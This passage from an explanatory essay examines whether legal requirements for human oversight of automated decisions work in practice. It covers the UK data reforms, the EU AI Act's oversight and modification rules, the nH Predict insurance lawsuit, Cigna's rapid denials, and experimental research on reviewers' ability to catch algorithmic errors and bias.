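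This wording is stricter about token reviewers than "solely", but the Act restricts automation less. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let a model make significant decisions, unless the decision draws on sensitive data such as health records. Instead, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For many decisions, a person with the power to override the model therefore gets involved only when somebody complains.

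Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 of the 1,000 loan applications it turns down, and a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant asks. If 30 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants ask, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the reviewer gets 75 requests, of which 30, or 40 per cent, concern real mistakes. She is much more likely to make helpful overrides than if she reviewed all 1,000 refusals, where only 10 per cent are mistakes, and she also hears from the applicant. But 70 wrongly refused people never ask. If those 70 are mostly people who speak little English or have little time, the reviews will help the applicants who needed them least.

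### Overriding outputs under the EU's AI Act

Article 22 mainly regulates the organisation that makes a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the company that builds the system (the "provider"). The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or control safety functions in products.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any case, and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two trained people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on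 it.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike Article 22, these provisions don't require a person to take each decision. A system can run automatically most of the time and still comply, provided someone is able to intervene.

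Most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026 but postponed them. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until the rules apply, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

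### When a manual layer becomes a modification

A deployer that adds its own manual steps to a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and must have the altered system assessed and documented. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

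"Intended purpose" here means the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A hospital or employer may have bought the system for quite different reasons, but they don't count unless they appear in those documents. Applied to a tool that ranks job applicants, the definition would probably work as follows:

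| What the employer does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A recruiter reads an application and disregards its ranking | No modification, since Article 14 requires the tool to allow this |
| Managers forbid recruiters to depart from the ranking | Probably a breach of Article 26, but the tool itself is unchanged |
| Engineers remove the control for reversing a ranking | Probably a substantial modification, because the tool no longer meets Article 14 |
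| Engineers retrain the tool on recruiters' overrides without the provider having planned for it | A substantial modification if it affects compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate |
| Managers use the ranking to choose whom to dismiss | Arguably a substantial modification, because the provider's assessment covered only hiring |

Standing overrides are the hardest to classify. Suppose an employer decides to put every applicant without a degree at the bottom of the list. If recruiters do this by hand after the tool has ranked everyone, the software works as before. If engineers build the rule into the tool, its outputs change for a whole class of people, and the provider's declared accuracy figures may no longer be correct. Applicants without degrees are equally badly off either way, but only building the rule into the tool clearly changes the system.

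A purely manual layer is probably best read as breaching Article 26 when it conflicts with the instructions, and as a modification only when it changes the system or puts it to a different use. One could argue that a manual rule that makes the ranking irrelevant for thousands of applicants is also a modification, because it might alter the system's intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use. But this would turn almost any departure from the instructions into a modification, and Article 26 already has a separate duty to follow them. The European Commission should answer this question in the guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96 requires it to issue.

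A provider can avoid much of the doubt by planning for changes. If the provider has tested its tool with a setting that excludes classes of applicants, an employer who uses that setting is doing something the provider foresaw. Article 43 also exempts changes in a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Changes in the thermostat that learns from its owner's overrides could qualify if it were a high-risk system, but a hospital's improvised retraining could not.

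### nH Predict and the doctors who sign denials

In American health insurance, the dispute is often about whether a doctor made the decision at all. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares patients leaving hospital with records of earlier patients to estimate how long each will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the federal insurance programme for older people.

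The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that patients still needed. According to the complaint, the company paid for only 19 days of therapy for Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The plaintiffs also allege that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. If that is true, employees had the power to override the tool but risked their jobs by using it.

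STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers wanted patients' stays to come within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the target was an average over many patients, an employee could still approve a longer stay, but she would have to offset it with a shorter one for someone else, so a patient's care would depend partly on which other patients that employee handled.

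UnitedHealth says that the lawsuit has no merit and that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. According to the company, the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The plaintiffs infer a 90 per cent error rate from the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18 and 99.98 per cent. This is the selective labels problem again, because the figure is weak evidence about denials that weren't appealed, even though it is good evidence that the people who appealed were right to do so.

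In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the other two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on documents in which the insurer told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case then moved into discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. The ruling did not establish that nH Predict made any of the decisions, or that UnitedHealth punished anyone for overriding it.

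In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending this kind of care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, went further. It bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

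California's rule restricts denials but still lets an insurer use software to approve requests. This makes sense if a wrongful denial is worse than an unnecessary treatment, and it saves doctors' time for cases in which their judgement could help a patient. But federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, so the Act would probably not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California.

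A doctor's signature also does little to guarantee that the doctor exercised judgement. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had used a sorting program to help deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a routine way to speed up payment. A licensed physician made each denial, but could hardly have considered the patient's history in that time. California's list of what the doctor must consider therefore matters more than its requirement that a doctor make the decision.

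### Whether people can do what these laws ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared what 41 policies asked of people with experimental evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, even when the policies are well meant. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and often can't tell the difference.

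Green also thinks the rules do harm by making faulty algorithms easier to defend. An agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system she didn't choose and couldn't check. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

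Green's earlier experiment with Chen, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, illustrates the problem. In 2019, they recruited members of the public online to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. They built the model for defendants from the records of 47,141 people courts had released before trial, using five facts about each, such as age and prior arrests. They then varied how the participants saw its predictions.

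Almost every version made the participants' predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own in any version. They didn't rely on the model more when it performed better, and their responses to it showed racial bias. Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers may behave differently from people doing an online task.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

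The fair system led to less gender bias in the final choices, although the participants' own biases still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. The participants were the kinds of people a real employer or bank would put in charge, so the study is serious evidence against assuming that a trained professional will act as a check on discrimination. However, their choices didn't affect whether anyone got a job or a loan, and they might have taken more care with real applicants.

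Another reason to expect this result is that even a careful reviewer may see too few cases to detect a bias. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews 20 of each will see about 12 recommended men and 10 recommended women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who examines 2,000 of each will see about 1,200 and 1,000, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

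The best reply to Green is that auditors should look for this kind of discrimination, while reviewers can still catch mistakes visible in a single file, as the hotline workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study often did. A right to contest a decision also lets people supply facts that neither the model nor the reviewer has, such as the driver's reason for his detour. Green's own proposal allows reviewers if an agency can show that they help.

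The reply doesn't justify laws that require reviewers to do everything. Article 14 of the AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, but it doesn't require the provider to show that overseers with these abilities make better decisions. The Act also has requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, so human oversight is not its only safeguard. Regulators should still be wary of a provider that responds to a known fault in its model by promising that someone will watch for it.

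### What makes the power real

The cases depend on much the same facts about the person who is supposed to be in charge. She needs the authority to change the result, and the guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer who is both authorised and competent to do so. A bank employee may be free to lend to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, but if she has only the score, she cannot tell whether it is wrong. She also needs information from outside the model, and often the simplest way to get it is to ask the person concerned.

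A reviewer needs time to use that information. One who has to clear 240 cases in an eight-hour day gets two minutes for each, which may be enough to confirm a duplicate account but not to hear a driver's side of the story. Speed matters even more when the machine acts immediately. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver had full power to brake but almost no time to use it after the final alert.

Penalties for overriding can be less obvious than the dismissals alleged against UnitedHealth. If a reviewer has to write a page of reasons to override but can agree with one click, agreeing becomes the safer and quicker choice, especially near the end of a shift. An organisation can even out the effort by asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she agreed. It should also appraise her on whether her overrides were right, not on how many she made.

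Then there has to be evidence that her review changes decisions, which is what the Amsterdam court looked for and didn't find. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors. Even if they never overrode a correct output, the chance that they would get through 200 cases without a single override is

0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent.

An office that reports no overrides in 200 cases therefore has either a much better model than that or much weaker reviewers. To find out which, it can slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue, make sure nobody acts on the results, and count how many errors the reviewers catch.
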